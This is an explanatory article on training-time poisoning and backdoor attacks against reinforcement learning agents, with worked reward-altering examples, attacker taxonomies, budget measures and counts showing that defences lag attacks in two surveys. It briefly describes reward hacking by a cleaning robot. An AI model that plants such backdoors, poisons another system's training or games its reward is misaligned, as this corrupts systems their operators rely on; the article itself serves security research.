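# Training-time poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning, and why they are less studied than test-time evasion attacks

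## Attacking an agent before and after it has learned

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers use it to build game players, robot controllers, recommendation systems and driving software. In an evasion attack, the attacker falsifies what a trained agent perceives, so that a sound decision rule produces a bad decision. A poisoning attack happens during training and falsifies the experience from which the agent learns, so that it learns a bad decision rule. Poisoning has had less attention than evasion in work on deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks.

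### How an agent learns

The learning program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as the arrangement of pieces on a board or the readings of a car's sensors. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Each such step is a transition, and the recorded sequence of transitions from one run is a trajectory. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much total reward as possible over the run, which may require giving up some reward now for more later.

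The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards counting for less. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1.0 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward.

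Many learning methods estimate a Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses an example with two states, in each of which the agent can stay or move to the other. Staying gives a reward of 1, moving gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that always stays gets a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that moves once and then always stays gets 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying has the higher Q-value in both states, so the best policy is to stay.

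An agent has to learn these Q-values from experience. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps a table of estimates. After each transition, it moves the entry for the action just taken part of the way towards a target, which is the reward received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. Only the actions the agent tries get better estimates, so it must explore by sometimes taking an action that does not look best. The simplest scheme, called ε-greedy, picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate.

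An online reinforcement learning agent gathers its own experience as it learns, whereas an offline agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and does not act until training is over.

### Three attacks, defined by what they change

An evasion attack doesn't change the policy. The attacker replaces the true state s with a doctored state s′, so the agent takes the action π(s′) instead of π(s). Ma and colleagues give the example of the video game Pong, where altering a few pixels can make the agent move its paddle down instead of up. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that perturbations too slight to affect human perception significantly lowered the performance of trained policies, regardless of the task or training algorithm. Once the attacker stops, the agent perceives correctly and acts as before, though any damage already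 done, such as a crashed car or a lost game, remains.

A poisoning attack changes the policy π. The attacker alters the data or feedback used for learning, so that a learning algorithm working as designed returns a different policy. The attacker may want the agent to learn a particular policy, called the target policy, or may only want learning to fail. In the two-state example, the offline record has four entries, one for each action in each state, and Ma and colleagues' attacker wants an agent that always moves. To achieve this, the attacker only needs to swap the recorded rewards, so that staying has a reward of 0 and moving has a reward of 1. The agent then correctly computes the best policy for the altered rewards. The effect lasts until the policy is retired or further learning on clean data corrects it.

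A backdoor changes the policy's response to one signal, the trigger. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model behave as the attacker chooses on inputs that follow a particular pattern. NIST (2025) adds that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, because otherwise the planted behaviour would lower ordinary performance and arouse suspicion. As with other poisoning, the change to the policy is permanent, but it affects the agent's actions only when the trigger appears.

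To illustrate the difference, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, and no choice affects later ones, so an action's Q-value is its average reward. Action A gives a reward of 1.0 when a warning light is off and 0 when it is on. Action B gives 0.6 either way. A well-trained agent chooses A when the light is off and B when it is on.

An evasion attacker who can make the light sensor read "on" can get the agent to choose B every time. The agent loses 0.4 reward per step until the attacker stops falsifying the reading, then goes back to A on the next step.

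A poisoner acts earlier, during learning. Whenever the light is off, the attacker subtracts 0.5 from the reward for A, so that A appears to yield 0.5 while B yields 0.6, and the agent learns to take B. After training, the attacker leaves, the sensor reads correctly and A yields 1.0 again, but the agent keeps taking B and loses 0.4 per step. Subtracting only 0.3 would not have changed the agent's choice, because A would still have appeared to yield 0.7. In larger problems, too, the gaps between Q-values determine how large the alteration must be.

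To plant a backdoor, the attacker subtracts the 0.5 only on steps where a small white square appears in the corner of the agent's camera image. The agent learns to take B when the square is in view and A otherwise. Testing the agent on images without the square would not reveal the backdoor.

### Cases that strain the definitions

A backdoor looks like poisoning when the attacker plants it and like evasion when the attacker uses it, since showing the trigger means controlling part of the input. It belongs with poisoning because the attack depends on a change to the policy, and the white square would do nothing to a clean one. The trigger does not have to be a mark on an image. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, separates backdoors that respond to a pixel pattern from those that respond to another agent's behaviour. In BackdooRL, an attack on two-player contests that *Plan2Cleanse*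 (2026) describes, the trigger is a particular sequence of moves by the opponent.

Timing is a less reliable test. *Plan2Cleanse* lists two attacks by Vyas and colleagues as "post-training". One of them, InfrectroRL, edits the parameters of a finished policy and uses no training data, so it is neither a training-time attack nor data poisoning. But it permanently alters the policy, which makes it much closer to poisoning than to evasion, and NIST has a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks that work through control of the model itself. The other attack, TrojanentRL, manipulates the rollout buffer, the store of recent experience from which the learner updates its policy. Despite the "post-training" label, this is ordinary poisoning under the definition used here.

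Some agents keep learning after deployment. A recommendation system, for example, may treat every click as a reward and keep adjusting for years. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out that test-time attacks do not change a fixed policy, whereas an attacker can change the policy of an agent that never stops learning. They cite the chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users deliberately taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release. For such systems, "training time" has to mean any time when new data can still change the policy.

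An attacker who controls another player's behavior can also attack an agent either during training or afterward. Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat an agent whose policy was already fixed, which is a test-time attack. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) places the hostile player in training instead. In its simplest case, the victim gets a reward of 1 for matching its partner's action, 0 for failing to match, and something in between, say 0.6, for doing nothing. If the partner always plays the same action, the victim learns to match it. If the attacker makes the partner choose between two actions by coin toss, the average reward for matching is 0.5, so the victim learns to do nothing, even though the attacker hasn't altered its sensors or reward rule.

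Evasion techniques can also be used for poisoning. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) applied the small input perturbations used in evasion attacks while a game-playing agent was still learning. Their attacker could not read the agent's parameters but knew its reward function, training algorithm and architecture. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) reports that the attacker could bring the agent to an always-losing policy in almost the same number of training steps that the agent would have needed to reach its best performance.

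Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, also trained agents on perturbed inputs, which made them more resilient. In this defence, called adversarial training, the developer alters the images but not the rewards, so the agent learns the right action for the altered images too. Someone who knew only that the training inputs had been altered could not tell Kos and Song's procedure from Behzadan and Munir's. The definition of poisoning therefore has to include the intent to produce a policy that the agent's operator does not want.

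Reward shaping, in which a developer adds intermediate bonuses so that the agent learns faster, is another example. In the best-known form, each state s gets a number Φ(s), and a step from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). When the discounted bonuses are added up along a trajectory, every term cancels except the one for the starting state, which the agent's actions can't change, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ma and colleagues distinguish poisoning from shaping by its goal, which is to change the optimal policy rather than to help the agent learn the same one sooner. The mathematics is otherwise the same, and Zhang and colleagues note that their attack framework would work equally well for a teacher who wants an agent to learn the right policy quickly.

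Reward hacking involves no attacker. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each load of dirt it collects may learn to tip the dirt out and collect it again. The robot receives the reward signal unaltered, but its designers specified the wrong reward. The outcome can resemble a successful poisoning, with high measured reward and useless behaviour, but there is no tampered data to find. NIST excludes failures that arise from design flaws, without an adversary, from the study of attacks on machine learning, so reward hacking falls outside it.

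### Why one alteration can spread

Poisoning is an older concern in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. In online reinforcement learning, poisoning can affect which data the agent collects next, because the agent's policy determines what it collects. A false label on a photograph in supervised learning doesn't affect which photographs come next.

In the two-action example, suppose the agent keeps learning after the attacker has left. It rates each action by the average of all the rewards that action has brought, and it has already received 100 poisoned rewards of 0.5 from A. It needs 26 clean rewards of 1.0 to lift that average above 0.6. But it now prefers B, and with ε = 0.1 it tries A on only one step in twenty, so those 26 trials take about 520 steps. If it did not explore at all, it would never try A again and so would never learn that A now gives 1.0.

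Suppose instead that the attacker had added 0.5 to B's reward, so that B appeared to pay 1.1. The agent again prefers B, and after 100 poisoned rewards it again needs 26 clean ones before it prefers A. This time the clean rewards come from B, which it chooses on nineteen steps out of twenty, so it recovers in fewer than 30 steps. Both alterations are the same size and make the agent prefer B, but the effect of lowering A's reward lasts nearly twenty times as long, because an agent that undervalues a good action rarely tries it and so collects little of the evidence that would correct its estimate. If the agent never explores, a single alteration is enough. If it tries A once and receives a falsified 0.5, then tries B and receives 0.6, it will choose B from then on.

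Alterations also spread through the Q-values, since each estimate draws on the estimates for the next state. Zhang and colleagues use a five-state corridor with a goal at the right end, where an unpoisoned agent learns to walk right. If an attacker gives a high reward for bumping into the left wall, the value of walking left rises in the state next to the wall, then in the state beyond it. The agent begins to head for the wall from further and further away, and collects more poisoned rewards when it gets there.

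An attacker can exploit this. In Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack, the attacker watches the agent's Q-table, alters rewards to steer the agent to a state where the attacker wants a particular action, trains it to take that action, and then moves on to the next such state. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of states, provided that the target states are few and the attacker may make fairly large changes. Attacks that ignore what the agent has learned so far can need exponentially many steps, because they must wait for the agent to reach the right states by chance. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) likewise say that the feedback loop makes it easy for clickbait to poison systems that recommend news or rank advertisements.

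An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset, so a poisoned reward cannot change what data the agent sees next, although its effect still spreads from one Q-value to another. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless regard offline agents as easier targets than online ones, because the attacker has all the data at once and does not have to poison each reward as it arrives.

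## How large the research gap is

In two recent surveys of deep reinforcement learning security, poisoning accounts for between a third and a half of the attack papers, but at most a seventh of the defence papers. The evidence that poisoning is less studied is therefore much stronger for defences than for attacks, where it is weak.

### Counting papers in two surveys

Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, sort attacks and defences into tables and mark each as training-time or test-time. They first released the survey in December 2022 and last revised it in November 2026. The tables have no totals, so the figures here are new counts, which include each paper only once even if it fills several rows.

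Of the 46 papers in the attack table, 16 describe training-time attacks and 30 describe test-time attacks. One of the 30 describes how to copy a policy by watching its behavior, not how to mislead it. Excluding it leaves 29 test-time papers, or about 1.8 for every paper on poisoning.

The defence table covers 35 papers, one of which is listed under two reference numbers. Demontis and colleagues mark only five as defences against poisoning, while 24 deal solely with test-time attacks. The other six are labelled "training time" but not "poisoning", which looks like a contradiction.

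This is because in most of these six, the developer supplies the attacker. Pinto and colleagues (2017), for example, train an agent to do a task while a second agent applies forces that disturb it. These disturbances happen during training, but they really occur in the simulation, and the rewards accurately reflect what the agent did. The purpose is to produce a policy that can cope with disturbances later. Tessler and colleagues (2019) do something similar by sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with an adversary's. Neither method protects a learner whose rewards someone has altered. The method of Havens and colleagues (2018) is a borderline case because it tries to detect whether an attacker is interfering with the agent's observations during training. Counting it as a defence against poisoning would raise the total from five to six.

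On the other hand, a count of five is lenient, because three of the papers fit only loosely. Everitt and colleagues (2017) study incorrect rewards in general, whether or not an attacker caused them. Wang, Liu and Li (2020) estimate a "confusion matrix", a table of how often each true reward is observed as some other value, and use it to correct the rewards. This works for errors that occur with fixed probabilities, but a deliberate attacker can choose when to corrupt a reward. The third paper, on BackdooRL, is mainly about an attack.

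*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 papers as attacks, only a handful of which are also in the first survey. Its table marks 19 as training-time and 18 as test-time, with 13 marked as both. Some of these marks are hard to defend. The table counts two papers on copying a finished policy as training-time attacks, and it counts Rakhsha and colleagues' environment poisoning as a test-time attack as well as a training-time one. Another entry, ReLara, is a method for helping agents learn when rewards are rare. Going by the survey's descriptions instead of its marks, 11 of the 24 papers poison a learner or plant a backdoor, nine attack a finished policy, two only copy one, and two are not attacks.

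Wu and colleagues list 28 defences, two of which are presented as countering attacks on the reward. One of those two is the confusion-matrix paper mentioned earlier. The list also includes "Data-centric Robust Learning", which shares the abbreviation DRL with deep reinforcement learning but reports tests only on image classification.

| Survey | Attack papers on poisoning | Defence papers on poisoning |
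|---|---|---|
| Demontis and colleagues | 16 of 46 (35%) | 5 of 35 (14%) |
| Wu and colleagues | 11 of 24 (46%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |

### How far the counts can be trusted

Demontis and colleagues wrote their survey for people who build self-driving cars, and driving research on attacks is mostly about test-time attacks. Thirteen of the 46 attack papers report tests on driving tasks, and only three of those involve poisoning. Without the driving papers, there are 19 papers on test-time attacks and 13 on poisoning.

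The papers' publication dates matter even more. All 16 poisoning papers are from 2022 or earlier, whereas nine of the 29 test-time papers are from 2023 to 2025. Research on poisoning continued after 2022. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), which is about training language models on human preferences, cites at least five papers from 2023 to 2025 on poisoning ordinary reinforcement learning, and none of them is in the table. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on agents built around a world model, which is a learned simulation of how the environment responds. It came out five months before the latest revision by Demontis and colleagues, who write that no attack has yet targeted such agents. Most likely, the revisions added new test-time attacks but no new poisoning attacks. If we leave out both the driving papers and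 everything after 2022, the count is nearly even, at 15 to 13.

The defence tables also have gaps, which could weaken the stronger half of the claim. Neither survey lists *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) or *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) as a defence, though both papers offer guarantees for offline agents trained on poisoned data. Both surveys also leave out *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the backdoor defences *PolicyGuard* and *Plan2Cleanse*, and a 2023 paper by Nika and colleagues on defending against adaptive reward poisoning. They also omit the theory of learning from corrupted data, on which Liu and colleagues cite four papers, with Lykouris, Zhang, Ye and Yang as first authors.

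That makes ten missing papers. The two surveys together list 56 defence papers, six of them on poisoning, so adding the ten gives 16 out of 66, or just under a quarter. This correction favours poisoning because it adds no evasion defences that both surveys missed. Adding missing attack papers in the same way would also raise poisoning's share of those, so defences would still lag behind attacks. The four theoretical papers are also of limited use to someone training a neural network. Liu and colleagues say such results usually rest on heavily simplified problems and measure how far a policy falls short of an ideal one that nobody can compute in practice.

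*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) noted that researchers were paying particular attention to test-time evasion, and that most of that work altered the agent's observations. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also called test-time attacks popular. The COPA paper said that a "vast body of research" had explored evasion and how to resist it, while the question of robustness to poisoning remained "largely unanswered".

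By contrast, the more recent *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) describes attacks on reinforcement learning in general, including training-time attacks, as extensively explored. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) both describe poisoning of standard reinforcement learning as widely studied.

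None of these statements is neutral, because researchers have a reason to call their own subject neglected and the neighbouring one well covered. The 2026 papers are about preference data, and their neighbouring subject is standard reinforcement learning. The papers' citations are better evidence than their descriptions of the field. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* cites 16 papers on attacks against standard reinforcement learning and only three on defences for it. One of those three, by Tessler and colleagues, doesn't address poisoning.

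### A shared start in 2017

Poisoning research did not start later than evasion research, so a late start does not explain the imbalance. Huang and colleagues published their evasion attacks on game-playing policies in 2017. In the same year, Lin and colleagues introduced the enchanting attack, which aims to lure an agent into a state the attacker has chosen. Demontis and colleagues describe the attacker as using a generative model and a planning algorithm to work out a sequence of actions that leads to that state.

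Behzadan and Munir's attack on a game-playing agent during training, which Demontis and colleagues call the first poisoning attack on reinforcement learning, is also from 2017. It may even have come first. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, credit Behzadan and Munir with showing that deep Q-networks are vulnerable to small input perturbations, and say that Huang and colleagues later supported the finding. (A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates Q-values.)

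Both kinds of attack were first developed against classifiers, such as spam filters, and poisoning was adapted to reinforcement learning more quickly. Demontis and colleagues trace evasion to papers from 2004 and 2005, more than ten years before anyone applied it to reinforcement learning. Poisoning took five years, counting from a 2012 attack on support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Targeted poisoning, which changes behaviour only in particular states, took one year, and backdoors took three.

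Researchers disagree on whether Behzadan and Munir's paper describes a training-time or a test-time attack. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* lists it among test-time attacks, while *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists it among attacks on observations during training. The attack is easy to misclassify because it is a poisoning attack that uses an evasion technique, so any count based on labels could be off by a few papers.

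Work on defences progressed more slowly for poisoning than for evasion. By the end of 2017, Kos and Song had retrained agents on perturbed images, and Lin and colleagues had published a detector that predicts the next video frame and compares the agent's action on the predicted frame with its action on the real one. A large difference suggests that someone has altered the real frame. For poisoning, the defence table's only entry before 2020 is Everitt and colleagues' 2017 work on corrupted rewards. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, is designed for an attacker who alters rewards to impose a target policy.

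### What evasion research has built

Evasion researchers commonly state the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent's task, consisting of its states, actions and rewards, and the probability of moving from each state to the next. In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues added an attacker ν, who replaces each true state s with a false one, ν(s), from a permitted set B(s) of similar states. The agent acts on the false state, but its reward and next state still depend on the true one. The robustness of a policy π is the lowest return, J(π, ν), that any permitted attacker ν can cause, and the defender looks for the policy that maximizes it.

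Suppose the warning light in the earlier example is on half the time and the attacker can make the agent's sensor show either reading. Without an attacker, the well-trained agent earns an average of 0.8 per step, because it earns 1.0 from action A when the light is off and 0.6 from action B when it is on. The worst attacker always reverses the reading, so the agent takes B when the light is off, for 0.6, and A when it is on, for 0. Its average falls to 0.3. An agent that always takes B earns 0.6 whatever the attacker does, and no other policy has a better worst case. But when there is no attack, it earns 0.2 less per step than the well-trained agent.

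According to the survey by Wu and colleagues, Huan Zhang and colleagues found that under the best possible attack, a policy that always takes the same action in a given state can fail, and there may be no policy that is optimal overall. In contrast, an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is best from every starting state.

Research on poisoning has no equally common framework. The closest counterpart is in the COPA paper, where Wu and colleagues look for a lower bound on J(M(D̃)), the return of the policy that training method M produces from a poisoned dataset D̃. The bound must hold for every D̃ that differs from the clean dataset by a limited amount. Because the formula includes the training method, a result about poisoning applies to a particular method and dataset, whereas researchers can test any finished policy against evasion.

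#### A common limit on the attacker

An attacker who could replace the whole image would defeat any agent, so evasion studies need to limit how much the attacker can change. Schott and colleagues give the usual limit, ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε, where the left side is the distance between the true input x and the altered input x′. With p = ∞, this distance is the largest change to any single number in the input, so no pixel may change by more than ε. Two studies that use the same ε, the same distance and the same game are at least testing attackers of similar strength.

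Poisoning studies measure the attacker's strength in different units. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* limits the change at each step and over all of training, and contrasts this with an earlier attack that limits the change to each batch of training data. The COPA paper counts trajectories, and treats replacing one as two changes, a removal and an addition. Liu and colleagues count a replacement as one change. They also count individual transitions, for an attacker who edits the data after someone else has collected it. The claim that a defence tolerates "ten changes" could therefore mean several different things.

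#### Shared tasks

Evasion researchers also tend to test on the same tasks as one another. Of the nine test-time attacks in Wu and colleagues' survey, five use Atari video games such as Pong, compared with only two of the 11 poisoning attacks. Three other poisoning attacks use grid worlds, which are small maps divided into squares, and the other six use team games, pole balancing, recorded robot data, vehicle control, text generation and abstract games.

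Although studies share tasks, Wu and colleagues say that deep reinforcement learning still has no unified way to evaluate security, and that most studies use their own settings and particular attack scenarios. A policy that does well against one paper's attack on Pong may do badly against another's.

#### Robust training

Researchers could develop defensive training methods once they had agreed on the problem and on a limit for the attacker. Some methods extend Kos and Song's approach and train the agent on attacked observations. Others, including one from Huan Zhang and colleagues, add a penalty when a small change in the input makes the policy act differently. RADIAL-RL, a method from Oikarinen and colleagues (2020), draws on techniques for verifying neural networks to train policies whose decisions stay stable under small perturbations. Wu and colleagues report tests of RADIAL-RL on Atari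 games, simulated robots and procedurally generated games. Some later methods come with proofs. CAMP (2025), for instance, trains a policy to maximise its certified radius, the size of perturbation up to which a guarantee holds.

Still, evasion is far from solved. Wu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no defence worked against attacks in general. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and often fails against attacks that it didn't include, while detectors can miss well-hidden ones. Attacks have also continued to develop. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, to produce false observations. In driving, Demontis and colleagues found only two defences that anyone had evaluated, one on a simplified straight road and one on cars crossing an intersection. They found no tests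 on a real vehicle.

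## What a training-time attacker must control

Poisoning attacks vary in more ways than evasion attacks do, and fully describing one requires answering five questions. The last column of the table gives the answers for the earlier example, in which a poisoner subtracts 0.5 from action A's reward so that the agent always takes action B.

| Question | Possible answers | Two-action example |
|---|---|---|
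| Which channel does the attacker alter? | Rewards, transitions, observations, executed actions, whole recorded steps, another agent's behaviour, or the training code | Rewards |
| When? | In a stored dataset, at each step, or after each episode | At each step |
| What does the attacker know? | Everything, part of it, or only what passes between agent and environment | The average reward for each action |
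| What is the budget? | A largest change per step, a total change, or a share of the data | 0.5 per step |
| What is the goal? | General failure, a target policy, a target action in some states, or a backdoor | A target policy: always take B |

### What the attacker alters

In a recommendation system, a click is the reward, the user is the state and the recommended item is the action. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* gives an example of tampering with each. An attacker can block a real click or fake one, raise a teenager's recorded age so that the system recommends unsuitable items, or slip a fake item into the list of recommendations.

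An attacker can also change the environment itself. The same paper gives the example of a mouse learning to find cheese in a maze where someone has added a second piece. After training, the extra cheese is gone, but the mouse still goes looking for it. The paper describes this kind of attack as more powerful than the others and harder to defend against. Defense is difficult partly because the mouse's experience was all real, so there is no false record to find.

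An attacker who falsifies transitions has to make them believable. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024), the attacker sits between the environment and the agent and changes both the reward and the next state in the recorded step. The attacker knows every state each action can lead to, so can always report a next state that was possible. The attack in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* changes only the recorded next states, and keeps the changes close to the size of the world model's existing errors.

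Other attackers interfere with the agent's actions. If a driving agent chooses to turn the wheel by 90 degrees, a small added force can make it turn by 100, and the agent attributes the result to the action it chose. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this attacker as more restricted than one who alters observations or the environment, especially when there are only a few actions to swap. In the two-action example with the light off, if the attacker carries out B whenever the agent chooses A, the agent estimates A's reward at 0.6, the same as B's. To make B look better than A, the attacker must also carry out A on some of the steps where the agent chooses B. An attacker who can subtract from A's reward doesn't need to change anything on those steps.

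*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) gives its attacker almost no control. The attacker can only append a message to each observation. It can't hide any of the original observation, change the rewards or the environment, or see what the agent does. The paper's real-world examples of such messages are digital billboards beside a road, tags on online content, and stock-market orders placed far from the current price.

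An agent that keeps its Q-values in a table is immune to this attack if its starting values don't depend on the message. Each state always comes with the same message, so the message only renames a row of the table. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so a well-chosen message can make learning about one state disturb what the network has learned about another. Lu and colleagues used this to lower their victims' rewards during training, and in other experiments they used the messages to steer victims after training. To find the right messages for Cartpole, a simple pole-balancing task, they trained 8,388,608 agents from scratch. The attacker needs a good copy of the victim's task, but no access to the victim.

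Mohammadi and colleagues' attacker controls the victim's partner. In their example, the partner chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the victim does nothing only because that earns a reward of 0.6, while trying to match the partner earns 0.5 on average. If doing nothing earned 0.4, no partner behaviour could make the victim choose it, because the partner must play one of its two actions at least half the time, and matching that action would earn at least 0.5 on average. An attacker who controlled the rewards could raise the reward for doing nothing above 1. In larger problems, even deciding whether a suitable partner policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method works in every case.

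An attacker can also poison training through the training code. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrojanentRL, a malicious replacement for the rollout buffer, a standard component that developers usually download and rarely inspect. TrojanentRL alters rewards and observations on the victim's own machine. If the victim suspects a backdoor and retrains from scratch with the same component, the new policy will have the same backdoor.

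### Inner-loop and outer-loop attackers

An attacker can poison a stored dataset before training starts, but has to poison an online agent while it learns. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) distinguishes two ways to do this.

At each step, an inner-loop attacker sees the current state, decides whether to poison the step, and if so alters the reward after the agent acts, without knowing what will happen next. An outer-loop attacker lets the agent finish an episode, reads the whole trajectory, and edits some of the steps before the agent learns from them.

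Waiting until the episode ends helps the attacker because an action's value includes later rewards. Suppose the attacker wants an action at step 10 to look worthless, and the rewards after that step total 7. Ignoring the discount, the attacker has to subtract 7 plus the action's immediate reward from the reward at step 10. The outer-loop attacker can calculate the 7 from the finished trajectory, whereas the inner-loop attacker has to guess it. This advantage disappears if the agent learns after every step because, as *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, the attacker can't change data that the agent has already used.

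According to the SleeperNets paper, an inner-loop attacker must have direct access to both the environment and the training system, and an outer-loop attacker must control the training process. It concludes that the two need the same level of access. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, argues instead that outer-loop attacks often need malware that can edit the training machine's memory, whereas a malicious simulator is an inner-loop attacker that never touches the machine's stored data. The later account is more convincing because a simulator produces every state the agent sees but cannot access a finished trajectory after handing over the states.

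Timing also matters within a single step. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) calls an attacker "strong" if it sees the agent's action before altering the reward, and "weak" if it must decide on the alteration before seeing the action. The poisoner in the two-action example is strong, because it waits until the agent has chosen A.

### What the attacker knows

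*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* describes three levels of attacker knowledge. An omniscient attacker knows the environment's rewards and transitions as well as the agent's algorithm and current policy. A monitoring attacker knows the algorithm and the policy but not the environment. A tapping attacker sees only the states, actions and rewards that pass between the agent and the environment.

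Most papers use "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge and "black-box" for one with none, but the definitions vary. Zhang and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the environment and can read the agent's Q-table, while the white-box attacker in the 2020 paper on vulnerability-aware poisoning doesn't know the environment.

"Black-box" is just as loose a term. It can describe an attacker who knows every state that each action can lead to, or one who knows only which states and actions exist and lacks the memory to learn from past steps, as in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the attacker starts with no knowledge of the rewards or transitions but watches a series of agents learn in the same environment, and can use what it learns from the early agents against the later ones.

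Demontis and colleagues call white-box attacks unrealistic but useful for finding out how bad the damage could be. The world-model paper defends its white-box attacker in the same way, and adds that the assumption fits cases where developers start from a published model, since anyone can read its parameters.

### Three measures of size

Let δₜ be the attacker's change to the reward at step t, in a training run of T steps. There are three common ways to state the budget:

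- The largest change per step is B = maxₜ |δₜ|.
- The total change is C = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_T|.
- The share of data altered is ρ = (number of steps with δₜ ≠ 0) / T.

Suppose rewards normally lie between 0 and 1 and training lasts 1,000,000 steps. One attacker changes every reward by 0.01, and another changes 500 rewards by 20 each.

| Measure | Every reward changed by 0.01 | 500 rewards changed by 20 |
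|---|---|---|
| Largest change per step, B | 0.01 | 20 |
| Total change, C | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of data altered, ρ | 100% | 0.05% |

Both attacks change the rewards by the same total, but the second attack's largest change to a single reward is 2,000 times bigger, while the first attack alters 2,000 times as many rewards. A paper can therefore make an attack look small by choosing which measure to report. The SleeperNets paper, for example, stresses that its attack needs to poison less than 0.05% of the data. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) points out that earlier backdoor attacks push rewards far outside the environment's natural range, and fail when the victim enforces that range. If the victim in the table limited every reward to between 0 and 1, the second attacker could change each of the 500 rewards by at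 most 1, and the total change would fall from 10,000 to 500 or less. The first attack would be almost unaffected.

The total change an attacker makes also means little without the length of training. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as attackable only if the total change can grow more slowly than the number of training episodes. A total that grows as the square root of the number of episodes is 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after 1,000,000, so the average change per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If the attacker needs a change of 0.01 in every episode, the total is also 100 after 10,000 episodes but 10,000 after 1,000,000.

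Attacks that change something other than rewards must be measured in other units. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts the number of swapped actions. The world-model attack limits the share of recorded steps with an altered next state. None of the three measures works for an attacker who controls another agent, because every recorded step is genuine and δₜ is always zero. Mohammadi and colleagues measure how far the partner departs from its usual policy. In the coin-toss example, the partner normally plays one action every time. Tossing a coin changes the probability of each of its two actions by 0.5, for a total change of 1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

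### What the attacker wants

The 2020 paper on vulnerability-aware poisoning argues that making an agent fail in general is usually harder than imposing a target policy. An attacker with a target policy already knows what the agent should do, but one who wants the lowest possible return must first find the worst policy. Without knowledge of the environment, that is as hard as learning the task. Pushing the agent towards an action with a poor immediate reward can backfire, because the action may lead to a state where the agent does very well.

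A target policy can be complete or partial. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a driving agent that learns to keep left where the law requires it to keep right, which changes its behaviour everywhere. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker name a set of acceptable actions for each state and ignore the states that don't matter. For example, an attacker who wants a delivery robot to turn down one street has no reason to use any of the attack budget on its behaviour elsewhere.

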